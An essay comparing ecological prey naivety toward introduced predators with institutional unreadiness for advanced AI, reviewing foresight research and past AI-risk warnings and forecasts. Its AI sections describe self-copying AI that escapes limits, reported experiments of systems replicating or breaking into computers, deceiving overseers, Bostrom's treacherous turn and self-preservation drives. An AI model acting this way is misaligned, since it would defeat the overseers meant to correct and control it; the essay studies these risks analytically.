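# Human foresight and the comparison between naive prey and societies facing AI

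## Prey naivety and why it has been compared with human unreadiness for AI

Prey naivety is the failure of prey to recognise, or respond effectively to, a kind of predator they have no history with. Ecologists use it to explain why cats, foxes, rats and stoats have done so much harm to the native animals of islands and of isolated continents such as Australia. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have drawn on this ecology because they fear that human institutions would meet autonomous AI systems much as island birds met the stoat, with defences that work well only against familiar threats. The obvious objection is that people, unlike prey, can imagine, model and rehearse a threat before it arrives.

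A standard example is the kakapo, a nocturnal, flightless parrot of New Zealand. *Predicting Predator Recognition in a Changing World* (Carthey and Blumstein, 2018) uses it to show what happens to prey with no experience of mammalian predators. Before people came, the kakapo's main enemies were birds that hunted by sight, including the now-extinct Haast's eagle. Sitting still was an excellent defence against them, because the kakapo's mottled green plumage blends into foliage even up close. *A parrot apart* (Powlesland, Merton and Cockrem, 2006) describes roosting birds that often moved only when somebody touched them, and then froze again after a few metres. Cats and stoats, however, hunt by smell, and the kakapo has a distinctive smell, which is why these mammals are such a threat to it, according to *Kākāpō behaviour*, from New Zealand's Department of Conservation. The bird's breeding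 habits add to the danger. The female raises her chicks alone, usually at ground level, and has to leave them at night to feed. The males spend two or three months of the breeding season booming for mates, a call that can carry five kilometres in the mountains.

Richard Henry had recognised how vulnerable the kakapo was, and in the 1890s the New Zealand government appointed him to establish a population on Resolution Island, which was then free of introduced pests. The plan failed because stoats swam to the island (New Zealand Birds Online, *Strigops habroptilus G.R. Gray, 1845*). According to Powlesland and colleagues, nobody made another concerted attempt until the 1950s. The Department of Conservation's *Kākāpō population reaches new milestone* (2026) reports 51 birds in 1995 and 325 on 1 September 2026. The recovery depended on conservation staff moving the birds to islands without cats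 or stoats and closely managing their breeding, not on the birds becoming less naive. *Harnessing natural selection to tackle the problem of prey naïveté* (Moseby, Blumstein and Letnic, 2015) argues that such protection can even deepen naivety, since animals soon lose their wariness where it no longer benefits them.

### The levels of naivety

Early versions of the hypothesis treated naivety as a yes-or-no matter. In 2007, Peter Banks and Christopher Dickman proposed a finer scale in *Alien predation and the effects of multiple levels of prey naiveté*, and most later work uses it. At level 1, the prey does not recognise the predator as a threat and shows no defence. At level 2, the prey recognises the predator but responds in a way that does not suit the predator's method of hunting. At level 3, the prey responds in the right way, but the predator is better at hunting than the prey is at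 escaping.

Carthey and Blumstein's example of level 2 is freezing in front of a predator that hunts by scent, as the kakapo does. The kakapo is not a clear case, though, because a bird that freezes at any disturbance may not have distinguished the stoat from other disturbances. Carthey and Blumstein also include a fourth level, which Carthey and Banks added in 2014, for prey that overreact. Overreacting is harmful too, because an animal that hides for longer than it needs to goes without food.

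The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Better recognition helps an animal at level 1, and may do nothing for one at level 3.

Banks and Dickman expected prey that survive a new predator's first attacks to move up through the levels as the predator becomes familiar. Frank, Carthey and Banks (2016), in *Does Historical Coexistence with Dingoes Explain Current Avoidance of Domestic Dogs?*, tested this on bandicoots, small Australian marsupials. An earlier survey in Sydney had found that bandicoots avoided backyards with dogs but not those with cats, although Europeans brought both animals to Australia about 200 years ago. One possible explanation was the bandicoots' long exposure to the dingo, a close relative of the domestic dog that reached the mainland some 4,000 years ago but never reached Tasmania. If so, Tasmanian bandicoots should not fear dogs. Frank and her colleagues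 collected reports from 548 residents in and around Hobart and found that bandicoots appeared about as often in yards with dogs as in those without. More than 25 of those residents said their pets had killed bandicoots.

The result fits the idea that prey can overcome naivety in 4,000 years but not in 200. But it relies on what volunteers remembered seeing in their gardens, and the margins of error are wide enough that the survey could have missed some mild avoidance of dogs.

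### How well the hypothesis stands

Few ecologists doubt the damage that the prey naivety hypothesis is meant to explain. *Novel predators emit novel cues* reports that alien predators have twice the impact on native prey that native predators do, and Moseby and her co-authors link introduced mammals to the decline or extinction of more than 20 small mammal species in Australia. It is much less certain whether naivety is the mechanism. Four meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, have addressed the question since 2018, and their results do not agree.

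A global analysis from 2020 is the most favourable to the hypothesis. It found that prey were naive toward exotic predators in the sea and in fresh water, but not on land. Naivety was strongest where the exotic predator had no close relative among the native predators. It also faded with time, and the analysis estimated that prey begin to defend themselves roughly 200 generations after the predator arrives.

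*Data from: Australian native mammals recognise and respond to alien predators* (Banks, Carthey and Bytheway, 2018) had already complicated the naivety hypothesis in the country where it seemed to fit best. Across 94 responses to predator cues, Australian mammals consistently recognised foxes as a threat, possibly because of their long experience with dingoes. They also responded consistently to cats, but in four of the seven available studies they took more risks. The paper concludes that a simple failure of recognition cannot explain the continuing harm from these predators. On the 2007 scale, this evidence moves the problem from level 1 to level 2, although seven studies are limited evidence for that claim about cats.

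Wallach, Ramp and colleagues (2022), in *Savviness of prey to introduced predators*, went further and judged the hypothesis unsupported. They gathered 26 studies, with 134 experiments on 36 species of small mammal, that measured how the animals reacted to the scent of a medium-sized predator living in the same area. The animals were about as wary of introduced predators as of native ones. The predator's size relative to the prey predicted wariness, but an introduced predator's resemblance to native ones and how long it had been present did not.

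For *Prey responses to foxes are not determined by nativeness* (2024), Wooster, Ramp and colleagues buried peanut fragments in trays of sand in the deserts of Australia, where foxes are newcomers, and of Israel and North America, where foxes are native. They placed fox droppings beside some trays and the dung of a harmless herbivore beside others. An animal that senses danger should leave a tray sooner and eat less of the food. Small mammals in all three regions became more vigilant near the fox droppings, to a similar degree. The Australian animals cut short their visits more than the others did, though they ate no less. When the researchers combined these results with earlier experiments on fox scent, they again found no difference between places where foxes are native and places where they are not.

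Much of the disagreement comes from what each group of researchers counted, including which habitats they covered. Both later analyses covered only land mammals, and the 2020 analysis had also found no general naivety on land. Ecologists can partly explain why prey on land differ from prey in water. *Using effect size benchmarks to assess when alien impacts are actually alien* summarises an argument by Cox and Lima that land and sea animals have met many waves of migrating species over their history, while freshwater animals have been more isolated. That fits the naivety of freshwater prey but does not account for naivety in the sea.

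Whether prey appear naive also depends on the cue used to test them. Frank and her colleagues cite captive tammar wallabies from a population that had lived without mammalian predators for 9,500 years. The wallabies tried to flee from a stuffed fox but not from the smell of one, so researchers who tested only scent would have classed them as naive. Scent experiments also provide little evidence about level 3, because a mouse's wariness at a tray of peanuts doesn't show whether it would escape from a fox.

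The third difference is time, which matters most for the comparison with AI. Wallach and colleagues deliberately excluded captive-bred and relocated animals and studied only wild populations that already lived alongside the predator. These populations descend from animals that survived the first encounter, and species that did not survive it are missing from the data. Wallach and colleagues accept that naivety toward an unfamiliar predator is real in the short term. They give examples from islands, from animals released from captivity, and from North American moose, which were easier prey at first when wolves and bears returned after decades of absence. They dispute the claim that naivety persists for generations. Some prey learn fast. One group of bettongs, another small marsupial, grew warier within 18 months of living with cats.

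The well-supported part of the hypothesis concerns first contact, since prey that survive early encounters often learn or adapt. If human societies resemble naive prey at all, they should resemble them most before they have any experience of the new threat. It therefore matters a great deal whether the first serious encounter leaves them able to learn from it.

### From invasive species to AI

In the AI version of the comparison, AI agents usually take the place of the predator. An AI agent pursues a task over many steps by taking actions itself, such as running programs or operating other software, whereas a simple chatbot only replies. People who make the comparison worry most about loss of control, in which AI systems act outside anyone's control and control is hard or impossible to regain. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025), which reviews research on agents that keep changing after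 their release, lists among the risks that an agent's goals may drift away from what its makers intended.

*Evolvable AI*, a perspective published in the journal PNAS in April 2026, is the fullest biological treatment. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, argue that AI systems may soon be able to undergo Darwinian evolution, in which systems copy themselves with heritable differences and the better copiers spread. In their "breeder" scenario, people decide which systems reproduce, as farmers do with cattle. In their "ecosystem" scenario, nobody decides, and whatever copies itself best in an open environment becomes common. The ecosystem scenario would amount to loss of control if people could not reverse it.

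They argue that AI need not be cleverer than people to be a worry. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works, illustrates this in *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* with the rabies virus, which has no intelligence but still manipulates the mammals it infects. Another part of the argument is that any imperfect attempt to limit reproduction favours the variants that escape the limit, which is how bacteria come to resist antibiotics. Breeding has made farm animals more docile over thousands of years, but developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, and a more able system may also be better at deceiving the people in charge of it. AI could also evolve faster than living things, because it can pass on what it has learned and need not wait for lucky mutations. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares this with how bacteria pick up useful genes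 from unrelated lineages, since a language model might work out what it needs to spread and then find the code for it. Müller and his co-authors conclude that people must keep complete, centralised control over the reproduction of AI systems.

TechRadar's news report on the paper is headlined *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'*. A long online essay from January 2026 makes a similar comparison. It lists historical precedents for how an artificial superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human, might go wrong, including rabbits in Australia, brown tree snakes in Guam, rats on oceanic islands, and the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires. In each case, a small force with an advantage took over a much larger system. Such a list can show that takeovers happen but not how often, because its compiler has no reason to include newcomers that had an advantage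 and failed.

These arguments mostly concern the newcomer's strength, and in the ecologists' terms they point to level 3, where prey respond correctly and lose anyway. The comparison with naive prey adds that governments and companies may fail at level 1, by not recognising the danger, or at level 2, by responding with tools made for something else. This can be called institutional naivety, the failure of an organisation or government to recognise or counter a kind of threat it has not met, even if some of its members foresaw it. The comparison with kakapo is imperfect because no kakapo foresaw the threat, and because people are building AI themselves and could in principle build it differently or stop.

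The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in Quillette's *Why AI is not about to go feral* (2026) and a commentary in PNAS, agrees that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a grave threat. But he thinks Müller and his co-authors overstate how near it is, and he describes today's AI as domesticated. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or broke into other computers to do so. They concede that none of this is yet the product of evolution, so Boudry's point about timing largely stands. Their stronger argument is against waiting, and it draws on COVID-19. Before the pandemic, they write, all the conceivable routes by which a new animal disease could reach people were already known, and stricter regulation could have constrained them.

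If that is right, a lack of imagination was hardly the problem before the pandemic. Does foresight, the ability to picture an event and act on it before it happens, make human societies too different from naive prey for the comparison to hold? Or do institutions prepare mainly for what they have already suffered?

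## What foresight would have to do to break the comparison

A population can acquire a defence against a new enemy by evolving it, by learning from encounters that its members survive, or by simulating an encounter that has not happened yet. *Towers and Trees* (Godfrey-Smith, 2025) summarises a similar scheme that the philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed in the 1990s. "Darwinian" creatures adapt only through mutation and natural selection. "Skinnerian" creatures also learn by trial and error during their lives. "Popperian" creatures can test actions in their heads and carry out only the better ones. "Gregorian" creatures add social tools, especially language.

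Evolution and learning produce defences only after some of the population has met the enemy. Foresight breaks the comparison only if it gives people a working defence before the first serious encounter, or lets them prevent that encounter.

### Mental time travel

Psychologists study this kind of simulation as "mental time travel", a term Thomas Suddendorf and Michael Corballis coined for the ability to mentally relive past events and imagine living through possible future ones. Their 2007 paper, *The evolution of foresight*, ranks the ways animals prepare for the future by how flexible they are. Instinct is the least flexible. A hibernating animal may hoard food for winter without ever having experienced one, which works as long as winters keep coming. Learned associations adjust to local conditions, but they need a prompt, such as a sound that has come before food in the past. General knowledge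 needs no prompt. Episodic memory, the memory of particular events, is the most flexible because a person can rearrange remembered people, places and actions into an event that never took place.

Suddendorf and Corballis think episodic memory is for imagining the future. It is an unreliable record of the past, but a good source of parts for imagined events. They point to amnesic patients who could not answer simple questions about what happened yesterday or what might happen tomorrow. Children begin to answer both kinds of question accurately at around age four. Patients with depression who have trouble retrieving specific memories also have trouble imagining specific future episodes.

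If they are right, foresight depends more on experience than the objection to the prey comparison supposes. People have to build their idea of a new kind of threat from the threats, stories and general knowledge they already have. They can combine these without limit, so they can picture something unprecedented, but they are likely to picture it most accurately where it resembles something familiar.

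Researchers have long disputed whether other animals can do any of this. In 2007, Suddendorf and Corballis found no convincing evidence that they can. To pass their test, an animal must act voluntarily to solve a problem that is not yet present, and researchers must be able to rule out chance, instinct and simple learning. Storing food is not enough to pass. In one experiment, rats kept hiding food in parts of a maze where it later repeatedly spoiled or disappeared, even though they avoided those places when retrieving it.

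Apes did better in an experiment by Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call. They taught bonobos and orangutans to use a tool to get grapes out of an apparatus, then let them choose from two suitable and six unsuitable tools and made them wait an hour before they could use one. On average the apes took a suitable tool away and brought it back in 7 of 16 trials, and one orangutan did so in 15. Suddendorf objected that the same tools worked every time, so the apes might have come to associate them with grapes. Mulcahy and Call ran a control to rule this out, but on different animals. The apes also presumably wanted grapes throughout, so the experiment left open the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis that nonhuman animals cannot act for a need they do not currently feel.

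Later work has challenged that hypothesis. *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* (2024) reports that scrub jays and Eurasian jays appear to plan for needs that differ from their present ones, and treats this as clear evidence against the hypothesis. Scrub jays also prefer to store food in places where they have learned to expect none the next morning, though Canada jays do not. Critics deny that such behaviour amounts to human-like foresight, and some of the findings have failed to replicate. In *Measuring episodic memory and mental time travel*, Collaro, Barton and colleagues (2024) explain that the argument is hard to settle because animals pass behavioural tests of episodic memory but, without language, cannot show that they are projecting themselves into another time. *Time in mind*, a review of research on how minds handle time, favours the view that this ability is graded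 and that many species have it to some extent.

This dispute has limited bearing on the comparison with naive prey. A jay that stores food for breakfast or an ape that keeps a tool is preparing for a familiar kind of problem. None of these experiments shows an animal preparing for a kind of enemy that neither it nor its ancestors have met, and people can at least attempt that.

### What protects prey from unfamiliar predators

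The objection also assumes that prey have no defence against a predator they have never experienced. Carthey and Blumstein list several mechanisms that can protect such prey. One is the archetype, a set of predators against which the same defences work. Prey that know one predator in the set may be prepared for another they have never seen. Biologists often use the taxonomic family as a rough guide to which predators share an archetype.

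Prey can also respond to general danger cues, or "labels", that many predators share, such as large, forward-facing eyes or the sulphurous compounds from digested meat that may be in the urine or droppings of any species of predator. Among fish, large, fast-moving strangers are more likely to be predators than small, slow ones. The crudest label is novelty. An animal with neophobia, a fear of anything new, can avoid a predator without knowing what it is.

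Experience of one predator can sometimes preserve defences against others. Scimex, a science news site, carries a researcher's account of woylies, small marsupials that conservationists breed in fenced havens. Woylies that shared a haven with the chuditch, a native predator, were much warier than those in predator-free havens. When researchers released some of these warier woylies among cats and foxes, they survived as well as wild woylies over ten months. The researchers did not release any woylies from the predator-free havens for comparison, so they could not measure how much living with the chuditch had improved survival.

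These mechanisms protect prey to different degrees. Prey that recognise an archetype have a response that works, and their main risk is overreacting. Prey that recognise only "danger" may use a defence that evolved against something else, which puts them at level 2 of the ecologists' scale. Neophobic prey also risk overreacting, because most new things are harmless.

Human institutions have rough equivalents of these animal defences. A rule that keeps a medicine off the market until its maker has shown it to be safe works somewhat like neophobia, because it can prevent harms the regulator did not foresee. A government that treats an AI agent as a new kind of computer virus is relying on an archetype, and how well this works depends on how closely the agent resembles a virus. So a society can have some protection against threats nobody has imagined, and one without such general defences would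 be worse prepared in this respect than many animals.

### Training bettongs to live with cats

Conservationists have tried for decades to teach naive prey to fear predators, usually through simulated encounters. Trainers present a stuffed fox or the smell of a cat and pair it with something unpleasant, such as a squirt from a water pistol or a flying rubber band. *So you want to cat-proof a bettong*, an article in The Conversation by researchers who work with the animals, describes this method and calls its results "generally poor or short lived". Moseby and colleagues accept that such training can change behaviour, but their 2015 paper argues for exposing prey to small numbers of real predators instead.

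Some simulated training programmes report large gains. South West NRM's *Improving possum rehabilitation outcomes* reports that the survival of rehabilitated western ringtail possums in Western Australia rose from 6% before its project to 77% after it. The project combined training with fox control, however, so those figures cannot show how much the training contributed.

The bettongs that grew warier within 18 months were part of a controlled trial of exposure to real predators, reported by West, Letnic and colleagues (2017) in *Predator exposure improves anti-predator responses in a threatened mammal*. They came from a population whose island ancestors had lived largely without mammalian predators for more than 7,000 years. The researchers moved 352 burrowing bettongs into a fenced area of 26 square kilometres at Arid Recovery, a private reserve in South Australia. One feral cat already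 lived there, and the researchers added five sterilised cats the following winter. They put a second group in a nearby cat-free enclosure as a control.

To measure wariness, an observer followed the signal from a bettong's radio collar at night, walked towards the animal at half a metre per second, and recorded how close they got before it fled. Six months after the move, before the extra cats arrived, the two groups had changed by about the same amount. At 12 and 18 months, the bettongs living with cats had increased their flight distance by about 18 metres more than the control animals. They also approached food trays more slowly, although they spent no more time looking around while they ate. The researchers had tested the same individuals before and after, so they attributed the change in flight distance to learning. They measured only seven animals in each group at 18 months.

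Evolution seems to have contributed later. Moseby, Van der Weyde and colleagues report in *Addressing prey naivety in native mammals by accelerating selection for antipredator traits* that after five years with cats, the bettong population had larger hind feet and longer flight distances than the control population. When the researchers put bettongs from both populations in the same environment, the descendants of the cat-exposed animals still had larger feet, which suggests they had inherited the trait.

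None of this shows that the bettongs had become better at surviving. Bannister, Letnic and colleagues (2021), in *Individual traits influence survival of a reintroduced marsupial*, tested whether they had by releasing cat-exposed and naive bettongs together into another paddock with cats. In the first release, in 2017, 3 of 19 cat-exposed animals and 1 of 20 naive ones were alive after about 100 days. DNA evidence identified cats as the killers in 88% of the deaths. The researchers then reduced cat density from about 0.41 to 0.11 per square kilometre and released a second group of bettongs a year later. In that group, 96% survived the first 100 days.

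Across both releases, the chance of surviving 100 days was 58% for cat-exposed bettongs and 55% for naive ones. These estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate benefit from training. The releases were also in different years, with more than twice as much rabbit activity in the first, so cat numbers may not explain the whole difference in survival between them. Even so, the contrast between 10% and 96% survival is hard to explain without the cats. Bannister and colleagues suggest that bettongs may be "outgunned", which would put them at level 3.

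Greater bilbies, also small marsupials, gained more from the same treatment. The University of New South Wales (UNSW) news release *Predator exposure can help vulnerable species survive in the wild* (2019) reports that 71% of naive bilbies died in the week after release, compared with 33% of those that had lived with cats. Real encounters can therefore teach at least some species a useful defence, but only if enough animals survive them, which is why people limit the number of predators. UNSW's *Back from the brink* describes a newer "Wild Training Zone" of 100 square kilometres, where managers keep cats at about a tenth of their numbers outside while bettongs, bilbies and other animals learn.

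### Foresight at each level of naivety

Foresight can help most at level 1 because people, unlike naive bettongs, can learn to recognise a danger from a description before anyone has met it. Once somebody has imagined an AI agent that copies itself to other computers, engineers can work out what traces it would leave and look for them, and governments can test agents for the ability.

At level 2, much depends on how accurate the picture is. A Popperian creature rejects the actions that fail in its own model, so with a bad model it may reject a good defence and keep a useless one. People who imagine a threat by drawing on remembered ones are also likely to choose remembered remedies. For instance, an official who thinks of a dangerous AI system as a faulty product will think of a recall, which would accomplish little if the system had already spread to computers its maker did not control.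 Even a sensible response can fail on one detail, as Richard Henry's island refuge for the kakapo did when stoats swam to it.

Foresight does not by itself help anyone at level 3. A beginner at chess can predict defeat by a grandmaster, even describe roughly how it will happen, and still lose. But foresight can give people time, which they might use to strengthen their defences or keep the opponent weak. The bettong releases suggest that weakening the opponent can matter more than training the defenders. With AI, that could mean limiting what agents can do or which systems they can reach, instead of relying on people to outwit them.

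Foresight can also cause false alarms, which in prey come mostly from neophobia, the fear of unfamiliar things. People can imagine dangers that do not exist, and precautions against them waste resources. An institution that has acted on several false alarms may become slower to act on the next warning, even if it is correct.

### Prey do not build their predators

A good reply to the pessimism about level 3 is that people decide which AI systems to train, what to train them for and whom to give them to, whereas prey have no say in whether a predator arrives or what it is like. If people could foresee an opponent they couldn't beat, they could decline to build it, or build something that stays under their control instead. Müller and his co-authors take this approach when they demand centralised control over the reproduction of AI systems, which is meant to stop the dangerous version from ever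 appearing.

People can choose whether to build advanced AI, whereas the kakapo had no choice about the arrival of stoats. This difference weakens the comparison with prey where it is most frightening, but it helps only if the people who foresee the danger can influence the people who build AI. Many companies and several governments develop advanced AI, and each may expect a rival to build whatever it gives up. The builders also profit from what they make, which gives them a motive to doubt bad news about it. The kakapo had no such reason to want stoats. The builders' control over the result is also incomplete, because training can produce abilities and habits that nobody specified.

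### From individual to institutional foresight

Individuals do the mental time travel, so its usefulness to a society depends on whether they can share the results. *Mental time travel in animals* (2024) describes Corballis's suggestion that language may have evolved relatively late, partly for this purpose. Language lets one person act on a danger that another has imagined. Dennett's Gregorian creatures have the same advantage over Popperian ones.

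Sharing a picture of the future does not ensure that anyone acts on it. Even one person can foresee a harm and not act to avoid it, as many smokers do when they picture the illness that smoking may cause and light another cigarette. In *Foresight has to pay off in the present moment*, a reply to Suddendorf and Corballis, Ainslie (2007) argued that foresight requires an adequate incentive in the present as well as a scenario built from memories.

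The problem is worse in an institution, because the people who foresee a harm are often not the ones with an incentive to prevent it. A scientist may foresee the harm, a minister may control the money, and the voters who would benefit may not be born yet. An institution can therefore act naively even when individuals within it foresee the harm.

For a society to have a defence ready before the first encounter, somebody must imagine the danger and warn people who can act. Those people must believe the warning and find the money to prepare. The organisations involved must then rehearse the plan so that it works in practice, and maintain what they have built even while no threat appears.

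The length of the chain matters because the chances of success at each step multiply. Let *p*₁ be the chance that somebody imagines the danger, *p*₂ the chance that a warning follows if they do, and so on through belief, funding, rehearsal and maintenance. The chance that every step succeeds is the product *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃*p*₄*p*₅*p*₆. If each step succeeds four times out of five once the steps before it have succeeded, the product is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. The figure of four in five is invented, and real institutions can sometimes skip a step, for example when a small accident persuades people whom no argument had moved. Still, a society could be fairly good at every step and be unprepared most of the time, and we can infer little about the other five steps from evidence that people imagined a danger well.

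Societies can let their defences lapse much as animals lose their wariness in safe places. Carthey and Blumstein note that animals tend to lose unused defences if keeping them uses energy or takes time away from feeding. Stockpiles, trained staff and inspection teams also use resources, because a government has to pay for them every year and the people involved could be doing other work. After a quiet decade, these protections look wasteful whether they prevented a disaster or none was coming.

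### The Collingridge dilemma

Even a society that was good at every step would face a timing problem that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change it cheaply, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, the rest of society has adapted to the technology, and changing it has become slow and expensive.

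Collingridge gave the example of a British royal commission that examined the motor car in the early 1900s and thought its most serious problem was the dust thrown up from untarred roads. If the commissioners had foreseen congestion, exhaust fumes and road deaths, they could have changed how car use developed far more easily than anyone could after towns had spread out to suit drivers. But they would have had almost no evidence to prove their case.

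AI agents fit this pattern closely. Wide use provides the best evidence of how they fail, but it also makes them hard to withdraw, because firms dismiss the staff who used to do the work and build new products on top of the agents. Some decisions become irreversible much earlier. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned), anyone can keep a copy, and nobody can recall every copy.

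Better foresight eases only one side of the dilemma. A well-informed person who correctly predicts the harm a young technology will do still has to persuade others before the harm occurs. This is difficult because the correct prediction then looks much like several mistaken ones.

Collingridge advised decision-makers to assume they would be wrong and to favour technologies whose faults they could find quickly and correct easily, rather than rely on better forecasting. Officials would then need much less foresight, since they would not have to know which harm was coming as long as they could still change course. This works less well for loss of control, which by definition means that people lose the ability to correct the mistake. Proof of that danger could come too late to act on, so an institution that wants to act in time has to accept some false alarms.

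## How well the dangers of AI were imagined in advance

People imagined the dangers of AI very early. In 1863 the novelist Samuel Butler wrote that machines would in time become the dominant beings on the planet, and he recommended destroying every one of them. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, compiled a timeline of such ideas up to 1993 and found that they grew over many decades as writers passed them on. But a long history of warnings proves little by itself. Nobody can prepare for something as vague as "machines will take over", so it matters what each writer expected to happen and why.

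### From Turing to Bostrom

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, discussed the dangers of thinking machines in two BBC radio talks in 1951. In one, he said that a thinking machine might think better than people do. Even if people kept it subservient, perhaps by "turning off the power at strategic moments", they would feel greatly humbled. He compared this with the possibility that pigs or rats might overtake us, which troubles nobody because we have lived with them for so long without their getting much cleverer. He thought the danger from machines was closer, and that if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within a thousand years. In the other talk, he said that machines could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage.

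Turing did not explain how machines would take control or what anyone should do about it. He referred his listeners to Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon*, and historians still disagree about how serious he was.

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, was much more specific about the dangers. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) began with a checkers program that learned from past games and could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of training. Wiener accepted that people can probably understand any machine they build, given long enough, but he worried that a fast machine may do damage before they have understood it. An off switch doesn't solve this, because somebody has to know when to use it. He compared the operators to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are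 healthy but who cannot stand because the body sends no information about its position.

Wiener also worried that a machine might be given the wrong goal. If a machine learned to fight a nuclear war by playing war games, and the rules for winning differed from what the country actually wanted, it might win "a nominal victory on points" at the cost of national survival. He gave a more everyday example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, which bankrupts its owner by making bottles nobody will buy. He wrote that if people cannot effectively interfere with a machine once it is running, they had better be quite sure that its purpose is the one they really want.

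I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, added the idea of runaway improvement. In a 1965 paper he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design one better still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He believed that human survival depended on building one soon, and that somebody would probably do so before 2000, which did not happen.

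By 1970 Good hoped that people would thoroughly discuss the safeguards by 1980. In a passage that Muehlhauser quotes, he also explained why switching the machine off might not be simple. It could recommend its own operators, suggest paying them well, and later replace them with robots. James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention* (2013) reports that in 1998 Good returned to his old sentence about human survival and suspected that "survival" should be "extinction". He thought international competition would keep people from stopping the machines, and he compared humanity to lemmings.

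The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought these ideas together in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that almost any goal gives a capable system reason to pursue the same few intermediate aims, such as staying in existence, keeping its goal unchanged and acquiring resources. He also described a "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well while it is weak in order to earn trust, and stops once it is strong enough not to need that trust. If that can happen, good behaviour in a test is poor evidence of how a system will behave later.

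Bostrom's book opens with a fable about sparrows who decide to raise an owl to help them build nests and watch for the neighbourhood cat. One sparrow asks whether they should first learn to tame owls. The others reply that finding an owl's egg will be hard enough, and fly off to look for one. These sparrows are hardly naive prey in the ecologists' sense, since at least one recognises the danger and they are bringing the predator home themselves.

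### Russell's aliens

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, told a story about how people had responded to such warnings. In *Human Compatible* (2019), a superior alien civilisation e-mails the United Nations to warn that it will arrive in thirty to fifty years, and gets an automatic reply: "Humanity is currently out of the office." In an earlier version, people tell the aliens to call when they get here. Russell wrote that version with the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek for a newspaper article in 2014.

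Russell complains that people had received the warning and nobody treated it as their job to respond. But the story makes the warning look clearer than it was. The aliens announce themselves and give a date, whereas the warnings about AI came from scholars whose colleagues often disagreed with them, and who gave either no date or, like Good, a wrong one. How urgently anyone should have responded depended on how fast the technology would develop, and people's expectations about that can be checked.

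### Forecasts that can be scored

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo published a year-by-year story called "What 2026 Looks Like". It described the rise of chatbots and had the age of the AI assistant beginning in 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* judged in 2025 that a reader who missed the date might take it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the four years since. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, was not a neutral judge, because he had just written the sequel with Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo had expected American limits on chip exports to China in 2024 and AI mastery of the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both came in 2022. He also expected a wave of AI propaganda, which had not arrived by 2025.

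That sequel was *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI systems take over the work of AI research and become far more capable than people during 2027. Its authors considered 2027 the most likely year for this, though their median estimates were somewhat later. In February 2026 they graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) and estimated that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario predicted that the best AI score on a test of software repair would reach 85% by the middle of 2025, but the actual figure was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion.

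The 65% figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75%, but almost half concerned computing power, and the authors thought this gave computing power too much weight. They also found most of the scenario's descriptions on track, including AI agents that impressed people in demonstrations but bungled ordinary tasks.

Authors may grade their own predictions generously, but other evidence supports a similar conclusion. FutureSearch, a forecasting company whose staff had found the scenario far-fetched in 2025, wrote a year later that many of its specific predictions seemed "scarily close" to reality. The gap in pace also seems to have narrowed. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a later re-evaluation, estimated that reality was moving at 70–90% of the scenario's speed.

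Kokotajlo and his co-authors are a small group who expected fast progress, so their success is little evidence that informed people in general saw it coming. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is better evidence. In 2022 it gathered forecasts from 169 people, who were either experts on particular risks or "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group assigned to what then happened in AI.

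| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

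The results surprised both groups, the superforecasters more than the experts. If the four outcomes were independent, multiplying the figures in each column would make the results about 65 times more probable on the experts' forecasts than on the superforecasters'. But a single mistake about language models could have produced all four errors, so the experts' real advantage is much smaller.

The forecasters expected much more progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air than there was, so they were not simply cautious about technology. Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute also found no link between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about long-term danger, so the results do not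 settle the tournament's largest disagreement, in which the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

More recent forecasts show the same pattern. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with AI progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most, and AI experts less. Only the heads of AI companies had mostly overestimated it, and only slightly. This makes warnings harder to judge, because the people whose forecasts were most accurate also had a commercial reason to make them.

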